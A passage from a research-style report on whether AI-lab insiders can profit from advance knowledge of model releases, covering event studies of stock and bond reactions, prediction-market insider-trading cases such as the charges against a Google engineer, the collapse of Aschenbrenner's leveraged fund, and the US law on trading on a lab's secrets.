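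Taboga warns that these are raw price changes and that other events coincided with them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again.

On 3 February 2026, the share price falls that followed the release of the Claude Cowork plugins extended well beyond Thomson Reuters, RELX and LegalZoom. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported falls of about 13% for the publisher Wolters Kluwer, 10.5% for the financial data company FactSet, 9% for Morningstar and 11.2% for the advertising group Omnicom. The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell only 0.84%.

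Three days later, financial companies' shares fell after Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fortune thought the model's skill at financial research was the likely reason, but noted that a coding assistant OpenAI released the same day also put pressure on share prices.

Cybersecurity companies' shares fell next, after Anthropic unveiled Claude Code Security, a tool that finds and repairs software weaknesses, on 20 February. In April, Anthropic said it would give only about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Software shares tumbled that Thursday, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). Investors seem to have paid more attention to what the restriction implied about the model's abilities than to the restriction itself, which an insider might have expected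 to help software companies.

### What happens after an average release

These episodes became famous because prices moved so much, which makes them a poor guide to the typical launch. An event study avoids this problem by measuring price changes around every event on a list. Researchers usually subtract the change they would have expected given how the rest of the market moved, and call what remains the abnormal return.

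Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) conducted the largest study of this kind for AI, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They used records of 380 trillion tokens of AI use to measure how closely each US company's share price moved with growth in AI use. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around the dates of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and of 36 releases by other developers.

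*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Daniel Björkegren, 2025) looks at US government bonds. Its sample covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025 and separates open models, which anyone can download, from closed ones.

| Releases | Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 by the five leading developers | Release day to 5 trading days later | Most exposed shares minus least exposed | +1.7%, or +0.9% after adjustment |
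| 36 by other developers | Same | Same | +1.0%, or +0.3% after adjustment |
| 24 closed models | 15 trading days either side | Long-term bond yields | About −0.1 percentage points |
| 23 open models | Same | Same | About +0.1 percentage points |

The adjustment in the first two rows removes the effects of market movements and some well-known patterns in share returns. After this adjustment, the 0.9% for leading developers is only weakly statistically significant, and the 0.3% could easily be chance.

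Someone who knew only that a leading lab was about to release a model could have bought $100,000 of the most exposed shares and sold short $100,000 of the least exposed. On average, they would have made about $1,700 in six trading days, before costs. More than half of that came after the day following the release, so an outsider who read the announcement and bought the next day would have got much of the same return. Advance knowledge added perhaps $700, plus roughly $400 for an insider who bought one day earlier.

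Borri and colleagues also cite a larger effect. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang found that after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT, companies whose work was highly exposed to AI gained about 5% relative to less exposed ones. That is still much smaller than the falls in Thomson Reuters' and Nvidia's share prices, because an average over hundreds of companies hides large movements in a few.

The bond results show that an insider could easily bet in the wrong direction. In economic theory, long-term interest rates should rise if people expect AI to bring either great abundance or human extinction, because they have less reason to save. But the economists Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around a set of mostly closed model releases, and Björkegren confirmed this. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so an insider who saw a remarkable closed model and sold bonds based on this theory would typically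 have lost money. The loss would have been small, since a fall of 0.1 percentage points in yields raises the price of a thirty-year bond by less than 2%.

Björkegren found an average effect on yields of about zero when he pooled open and closed releases. His results for share prices were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. He also has to assume that labs don't happen to release open and closed models when yields are moving for other reasons.

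### Launches that moved nothing, or the wrong way

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced more plugins, this time for investment banking, wealth management and human resources. It had developed them with partners including FactSet and the London Stock Exchange Group, whose shares had both fallen sharply on 3 February. Reuters reported in *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally* (2026) that the partners' shares rose and helped to lead a rebound in the sector. An insider who knew only the plugins' features might have bet on another collapse like the one at the start of the month, so knowing who the partners were turned out to be more valuable.

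*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a small event study of the same date. Trading in eight companies that sell older kinds of technology services was about twice its normal level, but their abnormal returns averaged close to zero. Trading was almost as heavy in the comparison group of seven software and infrastructure companies, so much of the activity may not have been specific to those eight.

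Most launches probably attract even less attention. *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026. One set of plugins at the end of the month apparently set off a $300 billion sell-off, though Olson acknowledges that blaming a market rout on a single trigger may be pointless. An employee who knew about all of these launches in advance would still have had to pick out the one that would move the market, which Anthropic itself seems not to have done.

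### What an insider has to get right

To make money, an insider needs to pick the right asset, direction and date, and the price must not already reflect the news.

The right asset to trade is often less obvious beforehand than in hindsight. Borri and colleagues found that, among large US companies, AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, had the share price most positively related to growth in AI use, while the chip maker AMD had one of the most negatively related. Choosing between similar companies is also difficult, as *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) shows with an ordinary takeover. When Cisco agreed to buy the software company Splunk, three of ten comparable companies rose relative to the market and seven fell. Datadog, which the study rated most similar to Splunk, fell by 2.4%, while Elastic rose by 3.3%.

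Whether a stock rises or falls after an AI advance depends on what other investors believe, and they may be wrong. According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1's release. A DeepSeek employee who correctly foresaw this and bought Nvidia shares on the Friday after the release would have been down 17% by Monday evening.

Profit also depends on when the market reacts. R1 had been public for most of a week before Nvidia's shares collapsed. A put option that expired on Friday 24 January would have missed the whole fall, even if its owner had known R1's release date for months. The delay also gave outsiders days to make the same trade, just as they had a trading day after the Cowork plugins launched. Foreknowledge is worth most when the market reacts at once, as it did to Kimi K3.

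An insider can also reduce the risk of bad timing by placing many small bets, but this soon gets expensive. In the SEC's earlier example, a put costs $220 and is worth $1,020 if the share falls far enough. If it is otherwise worthless, the buyer must be right more than about 22% of the time to make a profit. Buying one before each of 30 launches would cost $6,600, and at least seven would have to pay off for the insider to profit.

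It is also hard for an insider to know how much of the news investors have already guessed. Thomson Reuters shares fell about 22% in 2025, and the figures in Reuters' report imply that they fell roughly another 18% in 2026 before the collapse on 3 February. A cautious insider could have concluded that the share price already reflected competition from AI, and so missed the chance to profit from the collapse.

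Borri and colleagues found that, on average, the most exposed shares had already begun to outperform in the days before a major release. This could be due to rumours and public previews or to purchases by people who knew the date, and price data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

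## Have insiders been caught profiting from what they knew?

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using company secrets on prediction markets, but did not identify the employee or the trades. Wired first reported the dismissal in February 2026, in an article that Slashdot quotes at length. Earlier that year, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, had told staff in a message that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", and gave Polymarket as an example. According to Wired, this was the first confirmed case of a large technology company firing someone over prediction-market trades.

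OpenAI's statement is fairly good evidence that the breach happened, because the company knows what its employees could see and had little to gain from inventing something so embarrassing. But the employee's account isn't public, and no court has examined the evidence. It also isn't clear whether the bets won or what the secret was. The secret could have been a model's test scores, a launch date or news about the company's management.

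### Suspicious bets on OpenAI's plans

Outsiders have looked for other cases in Polymarket's records. Polymarket records bets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Each bet is listed under the address of a wallet, which works like an account number without a name. An analyst can therefore see when a wallet was first used to bet, and the subject, size and result of each bet made from it.

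Unusual Whales, a company that sells market data, searched this ledger for insider trading on events at OpenAI. It considered factors including each account's age, its trading history and the significance of the investment. A new wallet that stakes a large sum on one OpenAI launch and never bets again would look suspicious on all three. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, the earliest from March 2023. Many were bets on release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

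The most striking group of bets came in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser in October 2025, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, said that "the tell is the clustering". The wallets' profit would depend on the price they paid.

A smaller example comes from December 2025. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had spent the previous week betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has publicly identified the owners, and no charges over these bets have become public.

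### Why a flag is not proof

Even a good test will flag many innocent people if insiders are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts bet on a launch date and 20 of them belong to insiders. A test that flags 80% of the insiders and only 5% of everyone else will flag 16 insiders and 49 other people, so about three quarters of the flags will be wrong. If 200 of the accounts belonged to insiders, the same test would flag 160 of them and 40 other people, and four fifths of the flags would be right. To know how far to trust the 77 flags, we would need to know how common insider trading is on Polymarket, which is what the flags are supposed to measure.

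Some accounts look suspicious only because they were lucky. If 100 newcomers each bet on a different event at a price of 20 cents, about 20 of them should win, and a journalist who looks only at winners will find about 20 accounts with perfect records. The 13 browser wallets are harder to explain as luck, because so many of them arrived at once. But they all bet on the same outcome, so they would win or lose together and shouldn't be counted as 13 separate successes. A useful test would compare their number with how many new wallets bet the other way in the same 40 hours, and how many arrived before rumoured launches that never happened.

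Public clues can also produce a cluster. If a reporter writes that a launch is close, or someone finds a reference to an unreleased product in an app's code, many newcomers may place the same bet within hours. Another of Unusual Whales' examples is a new wallet that bet on Sam Altman's return in November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed him as chief executive. It made over $16,000 and never bet again. An insider might well have placed that bet, but newspapers were already reporting that investors wanted Altman back and that he was talking to the board, so a keen reader of the news could have placed it too.

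Even when a trader did have secret information, the ledger doesn't show how they got it. They could be an employee, an employee's flatmate, a supplier or somebody who overheard a conversation in a café. Saincome said the browser wallets raise the question of "whether the secret is getting out", which is more careful than saying that OpenAI's staff placed the bets.

The number of wallets is also a poor guide to the number of people. One person can open 13 wallets, so a single trader trying to look like many could have placed the browser bets. An insider who uses an old account with a long and varied history may never attract attention. The real number of insiders could therefore be well below or well above 60.

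A more convincing study would fix its criteria in advance, apply them to every contract about OpenAI and report how often the flagged wallets lost. If they won far more often than the prices implied, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but the traders might still have relied on public clues. Saincome thinks the data already shows that insider trading is "happening all over the place". That seems too strong for the evidence, but the dismissal at OpenAI makes the suspicion more plausible, since at least one employee was using confidential information in these markets.

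### The charges against a Google engineer

The case involving the largest sum concerns a Google employee, but the alleged secret was unrelated to AI capabilities. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who lives in Switzerland and had worked for Google since 2014. They accuse him of looking at unpublished figures for Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of the most popular searches, and then betting on which people would appear in it. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

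In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo opened a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon in May 2024 and found the search data with an internal tool whose banner read "Google Confidential" in red. Prosecutors say he risked about $2.75 million on related markets between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, a return of roughly 44%.

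Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* that he allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to come top, then placed new bets when the internal figures showed the singer D4vd in the lead. If the allegation is true, even someone with access to the secret data backed the wrong name at first, because the year wasn't over. Staff at an AI lab would have the same problem if they bet on a launch date that later slipped.

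Google's response suggests that any of its employees could have done this. The company said that the engineer had used "a tool available to all employees" to access marketing material, and that betting on it was a serious breach of its policies. An employer that wanted to prevent such bets would therefore have to consider its whole workforce, not only the few people who work on sensitive projects.

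The AlphaRaccoon account was about 17 months old when the charged trades began, so a search for brand-new wallets would have missed it. But its bets were very large, and they left a trail of cryptocurrency payments that the FBI later followed. Polymarket says it cooperated with the authorities.

These are allegations, and no court has convicted Spagnuolo. He faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, which carry maximum sentences of 10, 20 and 20 years. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him on the same day. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026), the agency wants him to give up the profits, pay penalties and accept a trading ban.

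His lawyers told the court in July that they were considering several defences, and on 2 September they asked it to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes a Wired report that he does not outright deny making money from internal information. His lawyers argue instead that the bets were gambling not covered by US commodities law, that the US has no jurisdiction over a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Google had placed him on leave, and by early December news outlets had reported no ruling on the motion.

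### Cases outside the AI industry

Another prosecution is further along. In April 2026, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket. *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000* (Charalambous, 2026) reported that he had pleaded not guilty and that the judge had tentatively set the trial for 7 December. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026), published that day, reported that the court had left it to the trial to settle whether his bets were swaps, a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. Spagnuolo's lawyers raise the same question, so the outcome could affect his case too.

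Much smaller sums have also led to penalties. In February 2026 the prediction market Kalshi announced that an editor of MrBeast's YouTube videos had traded about $4,000 on markets about those videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi fined the editor $20,000 and suspended the account for two years. Fortune (2026) reported that the editor's employer then fired them.

The exchanges haven't always been so strict. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once called it "a good thing" for people to have an edge over the market. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to make clear that users can't trade on confidential information. The run of cases in 2026 may therefore reflect more enforcement as well as more insider trading.

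### Shares, options and cryptocurrency

All of these cases come from prediction markets, and none involves trading shares, options or cryptocurrency based on knowledge of what an unreleased AI model could do. No enforcement case of that kind is widely known, although a thorough search of court and SEC records might find one. Spagnuolo allegedly used cryptocurrency to pay for his bets, but prosecutors don't accuse him of betting on its price.

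Insiders may still have made such trades. Investigations into share trading often take years, and software shares fell sharply only in early 2026. The possible profits were also large. The table shows what the $309,486 that the 13 wallets staked before the browser launch would have made if used in other ways. The contract prices are illustrative, and the last two rows use the SEC's example of a share that falls from $72 to $60.

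| Use of $309,486 | Profit if the insider is right |
|---|---|
| Prediction contracts at 90 cents | $34,000 |
| Prediction contracts at 50 cents | $309,000 |
| Prediction contracts at 20 cents | $1.2 million |
| Short sale of the falling share | $52,000 |
| Put options on the falling share | $1.1 million |

A prediction contract can return as much per dollar staked as an option, and more than a short sale. The stock market's advantage is its size. Investors trade tens of billions of dollars of Nvidia shares on a busy day, so an insider could bet millions without moving the price much. If Spagnuolo had spent the $2.75 million he allegedly risked on puts like those the SEC described, he would have made about $10 million, though he could have lost the whole sum if the share price hadn't fallen in time.

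The sums look small beside what lab employees can earn lawfully. The holdings reported when Anthropic went public averaged about $44 million per employee, although a typical employee probably has much less. Someone with even a tenth of that would be foolish to risk their job for a quarter of $13,000. Such bets might appeal more to new staff, contractors or friends of employees, who don't own much stock. A wealthy employee who wanted to use a secret would have more reason to trade stocks, where a bet could be large enough to matter.

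Those larger trades would also be harder to notice. A contract on OpenAI's next launch date depends on one decision by one company, so when a stranger stakes $24,000 on it two days before the launch, people ask what the stranger knew. A put on Thomson Reuters doesn't prompt that question, because the buyer might be a fund that expects poor earnings, a shareholder who wants insurance or a lawyer who has tried the latest AI tools and been impressed. A large bet also stands out more in a small market.

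Outsiders can't search for these trades themselves, either. Anyone can read Polymarket's ledger, so journalists and data companies could find the browser wallets without any legal powers. But ordinary investors can't look up who bought a particular put. If an engineer at Anthropic had quietly bought puts on a legal publisher in January 2026, journalists and data companies would have had almost no chance of finding out. Regulators can identify share traders more easily than Polymarket users. US brokers must know who their customers are, so the SEC can get the names behind suspicious share trades fairly easily once it has picked them out, while a Polymarket wallet has no name until somebody traces the money.

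## Does a correct view of AI's direction beat the market?

The secrets employees take from a lab soon go out of date, but a conviction about where AI is heading can last much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the best-known attempt to trade on such a conviction. He was an early member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. That June he published a 165-page online essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, and then started a hedge fund with the same name. The fund made very large profits for more than a year but lost about two thirds of its value in July 2026.

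### The essay and the trade

According to a New Yorker summary quoted in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), Aschenbrenner's essay predicted that by 2027 spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, software firms would struggle as AI automated their work, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. The New Yorker's writer, Stephen Witt, judged in November 2026 that all this had happened. The essay's political predictions have been less accurate so far. Dubach notes that Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028, and they are still commercial companies.

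If AI improves mainly through more computing power, as predicted, the labs will need more chips, memory, data centres and electricity, whichever lab wins. The fund therefore bought shares in the suppliers. It also sold software companies short, expecting AI to take their customers. In March, Fortune (2026) described the strategy as a bet that electricity and computing capacity were the real bottlenecks, though the fund also bought private shares in Anthropic.

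The fund's filing for the end of March came to $13.68 billion. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counts $8.46 billion of that as put options on nearly all the big AI chip companies. That figure is the value of the shares the options covered, so the fund would have paid much less for the options themselves. The puts may have been insurance, or a bet that the worst shortages had moved from processors to memory and power. The filings left out short sales and foreign shares, so outsiders couldn't work out the fund's total exposure.

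The fund grew very quickly. It first took investors' money on 1 November 2024, according to a history that kiankyars (2026) pieced together from regulatory filings. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the early backing at roughly $225 million, from technology investors including the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Fortune (2025) reported that it was a $1.5 billion fund by October 2025. Quiver Quantitative's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the fund gained about 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026.

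### How borrowing can ruin a correct forecast

Some of those gains came from investing with borrowed money (leverage). Stanciuc reports that the fund was leveraged about four to one, which usually means $4 of investments for every $1 of capital.

Suppose an investor has $1, borrows $3 and buys $4 of chip shares. If the shares rise by 25%, they are worth $5, which leaves the investor $2 after repaying the loan. If they fall by 25%, they are worth $3, and the investor owes all of it to the lender. Even if the shares then triple, the investor gains nothing, because the lender has already sold them. Someone who had bought $1 of the same shares without borrowing would have 75 cents after the fall and $2.25 after the recovery. More generally, an investor who holds L dollars of investments per dollar of capital loses everything when prices fall by 1/L.

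Lenders usually act before that point by making a margin call, a demand that the investor add cash or sell shares. After a 10% fall, the $4 of shares are worth $3.60 and the investor's capital is 60 cents, so the leverage has risen from four to six. To bring it back to four, the investor has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of the holding. If the investor is large, these sales push prices down further and can set off another margin call.

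Leverage can also ruin an investor through ordinary ups and downs. For an investor who keeps L constant, a standard approximation for long-run growth is

growth = Lm − L²s²/2

where m is the average yearly return above the cost of borrowing and s is the standard deviation of that return. Suppose AI shares return 30% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 50%. Without borrowing, growth is 0.175, and a typical investor gains about 19% a year. At four to one, growth is 1.2 − 2, or −0.8, and a typical investor loses about 55% a year. Both investors are right about AI shares. The best choice of L is m/s², which here is only 1.2.

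Brown (2026), a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, similarly argues in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* that there is a mathematical limit to how fast a portfolio can compound.

### July 2026

In July the fund lost money on both its long and short positions. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported for CNBC on 30 July that Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, the fund's largest holdings at the end of March, had each fallen more than 35% that month. Its short positions in software companies such as Adobe also moved sharply against it. Its lenders, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, were working with it to meet margin calls or sell positions in an orderly way.

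While the fund was looking for cash, someone acting for it telephoned David Mann, whose firm owned Anthropic shares, on Wednesday 29 July and asked whether he wanted to buy part of its Anthropic stake overnight. The call led Mann to conclude that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell". *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) takes this account from the Wall Street Journal. Because Anthropic had to approve any transfer, the fund could approach only firms that already owned Anthropic shares. It offered them a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours.

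The sale in that headline seems to have fallen through. According to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting, the fund agreed late on Wednesday to sell the stake for $3.5 billion to a group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia, then withdrew on Thursday morning. Instead, Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought about $16 billion of the fund's publicly traded positions, also at a discount. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays the Financial Times, still estimated that the fund had a $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

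Sosnick (2026) explained in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that AI shares rallied after Citadel took over the positions because the market no longer had a forced seller. Citadel could get a good price without needing a better forecast of AI, because it had cash on a day when Aschenbrenner had none. Aschenbrenner partly blamed short sellers who had targeted the fund's holdings, and compared the episode to a bank run. Short sellers may well have made things worse, but a fund without loans could have waited for the rally.

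The trading firm Jane Street, which had reportedly invested in the fund, lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pushed down share prices, according to Fortune (2026). In August the SEC subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. Fortune (2026) noted that the fund isn't necessarily the target of such an inquiry, which can end without enforcement action.

### Do the reported figures agree?

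Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports, from the fund's letter to investors, a loss of 65% in the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Both can be true because the loss followed a large gain, which Varun puts at 439%. That gain would have turned $1 invested in January into $5.39, and a 65% loss would leave $1.89, a gain of 89%. The reported July loss of 67% would leave $1.78, which fits the gain of about 80% that the fund reported to investors at the end of that month. The fund must then have gained about 6% in August and September.

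An investor's result depended heavily on when they joined. The table combines these returns with Varun's figures for 2025 and does not adjust for any differences in fees.

| Date of investment | Value of $1 on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of April 2025 | $6.53 |
| Start of January 2026 | $1.89 |
| End of May 2026 | $0.51 |
| End of June 2026 | $0.35 |

Reports of the fund's size vary more, partly because it changed so fast. The Journal put it at more than $20 billion in June. But Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness built major Micron and Sandisk positions before July tech rout* cites a Bloomberg report that $11 billion of Micron and Sandisk made up about a quarter of the fund's net assets on 30 June, which implies net assets of about $44 billion. The fund's returns imply a gain of about 46% in June alone, so it would have had about $30 billion at the end of May if no money came in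 or out. CNBC called it a $24 billion fund on 30 July but later put its peak at $45 billion, so the $24 billion could be an old figure or one from partway through the collapse.

A loss of 67% on $45 billion is about $30 billion, the figure Dina gives. Varun's estimate of $35 billion matches the fall in assets from $45 billion to about $10 billion, a fall that could include withdrawals as well as losses.

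The leverage figure is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At four to one, a 35% fall across the whole portfolio would have cost the fund 140% of its capital, but it lost 67%. Some of its capital was in private companies, whose recorded values don't change every day, and it may have sold some shares before the worst of the fall. The four-to-one ratio may also have applied only to its public investments.

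### Rebuilding

The fund stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, but it soon began investing again. Stanciuc reported that it had made a $400 million bet by 6 August. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC, says that at the end of September the fund owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept its whole stake, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5% of its assets. The same fall would have been far more dangerous in a large position bought with borrowed money.

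Aschenbrenner remained confident. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, describes his letter to investors, which is dated 24 November and runs to more than 160 pages. In it he also predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence. He promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never", and said he was hiring a chief risk officer. He expects to sell short again eventually and may borrow again, but less than before. The Financial Times had reported a few days earlier that he was already discussing loans with banks.

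### Do markets already expect fast AI progress?

A correct view of AI earns unusual profits only if other investors don't already share it. Interest rates are one way to check, because in the theory mentioned earlier, expecting either abundance or extinction should push them up. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest that long-term real rates (rates after inflation) could partly show what investors expect from AI.

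A simple textbook version of this reasoning is

r = ρ + γg + d

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth in their consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and d is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, g at 2% and no risk of catastrophe, the interest rate is 3%. If consumption grew by 17.1% a year, the economic growth that Anthropic staff's answers implied for 2030, it would be about 18%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, it would be 8%.

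Both possibilities are reasons to bet against long-term bonds. If the yield on a new thirty-year bond rose from 4.25% to 7.25%, its price would fall by about 36%. Long-term US government bonds yielded around 4.25% on average in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation, so bond investors as a whole were probably not expecting anything like 17% growth. Chow and colleagues also found that countries with higher growth expectations tended to have higher long-term real rates, which supports the growth half of the argument.

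Low rates may not reveal what investors believe about AI, because rates also depend on central banks, government borrowing and demand for safe assets. If AI's gains go to a few people while workers fear for their jobs, the workers may save more, which would push rates down. Uncertainty can have the same effect. The few investors who expect explosive growth may not have enough money to move the bond market, or may face margin calls years before the rest of the market agrees with them. Investors who expect extinction can benefit from betting on it only if they can borrow and spend the money beforehand.

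Event studies avoid some of these problems. Andrews and Farboodi estimated that model releases in 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. Björkegren calls the size of this effect a puzzle. Under Andrews and Farboodi's model, it implies that investors cut their estimate of the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by 3 percentage points, or their forecast of consumption growth by 0.6 to 3 points. But over the same period, forecasters moved their predicted dates for artificial general intelligence earlier.

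Björkegren's finding that yields rise around open releases makes this reading less convincing. Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors were reacting to the technology, yields should move the same way after both. He also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved after releases of stronger and weaker models, or after releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner and those that made them expect it later. Investors may be reacting to who will profit from a model, or to how much companies will borrow to use it.

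The bond results also have weaknesses. Björkegren's sample is small, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The changes were smaller in inflation-protected bonds, which most closely measure the real rates in Chow and colleagues' argument. An event study also can't detect progress that investors already expected, or news that reached them between releases.

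Bond prices therefore don't show that investors have fully priced in fast AI progress, but an insider who expects it still can't count on profiting from a bond trade.

### What one fund's record can show

Aschenbrenner's gains are some evidence that his view of AI was valuable, because he published it before he made the money. But his public positions amounted to roughly one big bet. The four largest all fell by more than a third in the same month, so their earlier gains can't count as four separate successes. He is also famous because his fund did so well at first, so a fair test would cover everyone who left a lab and invested on a similar theory, including those whose funds closed before anyone wrote about them.

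The record is even weaker evidence about the value of inside information. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI at least four months before the fund took its first money, and by then OpenAI had released o1, the model with the longest insider lead documented earlier in this report. Most of what he knew about specific models was probably out of date. His essay was free online, so anyone could have read it and bought the same kinds of shares. Working at OpenAI may have given him the confidence to act on a public argument that most investors dismissed, but an outsider who found the essay convincing could have had that confidence too.

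He kept close connections to the industry. His wife, Varun notes, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei at Anthropic. That is not evidence that she gave him confidential information, and he didn't need any to make his main public bets.

His time at OpenAI also helped him in ways that had little to do with forecasting. Wealthy technology investors gave him money even though he had no professional investing experience, and he bought private shares in Anthropic when most people couldn't. By November, before Anthropic's listing, that stake made up perhaps half of what the fund had left.

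## When is it illegal to trade on a lab's secrets?

Trading on a published argument about AI, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund mostly did, is legal. US law also lets people trade on facts they worked out for themselves, even if others have missed them. Trading on a secret usually becomes illegal when it betrays the company's own shareholders or whoever trusted the trader with the secret.

The table shows how US law treats seven things that an engineer who has tested a lab's unreleased model might do.

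| The engineer | What is clear | What is contested |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the lab's shares | Illegal if the secret is important to investors | Whether an early test result is important enough |
| Buys shares in a chip supplier | Can be fraud against the lab | Whether one lab's plans matter enough to the supplier |
| Shorts a software firm | Can be fraud against the lab | Whether the lab's secrets are also secrets about that firm |
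| Bets on the release date | The regulator treats it as fraud if it breaches a duty | Whether federal commodities law covers the bet |
| Shorts bitcoin | The SEC's fraud rule doesn't cover bitcoin itself | How far other fraud laws fill the gap |
| Tells a friend, who trades | Illegal if the tip was a gift or earned a reward | Careless talk and whistleblowing |
| Resigns and starts a fund | General beliefs about AI are free to use, and secrets are not | When a secret becomes too old to matter |

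### Selling the lab's own shares

Congress has never passed a general law that defines insider trading. Judges developed most of the offence from Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule against fraud. eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948) forbids "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. The rule doesn't mention insiders, so the government has to show that the trader deceived somebody.

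If the engineer sells shares in the lab, the buyer is the one deceived. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) that insiders have a relationship of trust with their company's shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or not trade. The engineer isn't free to publish the lab's secrets, so the only lawful choice is not to trade. The same duty applies to lawyers, accountants and consultants while they work for the company, and would probably apply to many outside testers. The law also covers unlisted shares, so it protects people who buy shares in a private lab.

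The engineer's motive may not matter. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1 (*Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), a sale is based on secret information if the seller was aware of it at the time. An engineer who knows that a launch has failed and sells shares to buy a house is at risk, even if they would have sold anyway. They have a defence if they signed a contract, gave an instruction or adopted a written trading plan before they learned the secret.

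Courts disagree about this test. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, points out that the federal appeals court in New York has accepted knowing possession of the secret as enough, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has required proof that the trader used it. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, but the Ninth Circuit's decision dates from 1998, before the SEC wrote its rule, and prosecutors in New York sometimes charge people who live elsewhere.

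Michael and colleagues also note that keeping shares is generally not insider trading, because the law requires a purchase or a sale. Suppose the engineer had planned to sell $1 million of the lab's shares but kept them after seeing a remarkable test result. If the shares rose by 30% when the model came out, the engineer would be $300,000 richer because of a secret and would probably have broken no insider-trading law. Many lab employees own far more stock than they could afford to buy, so keeping it may be their most valuable lawful use of foreknowledge.

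### How important is a half-trained model?

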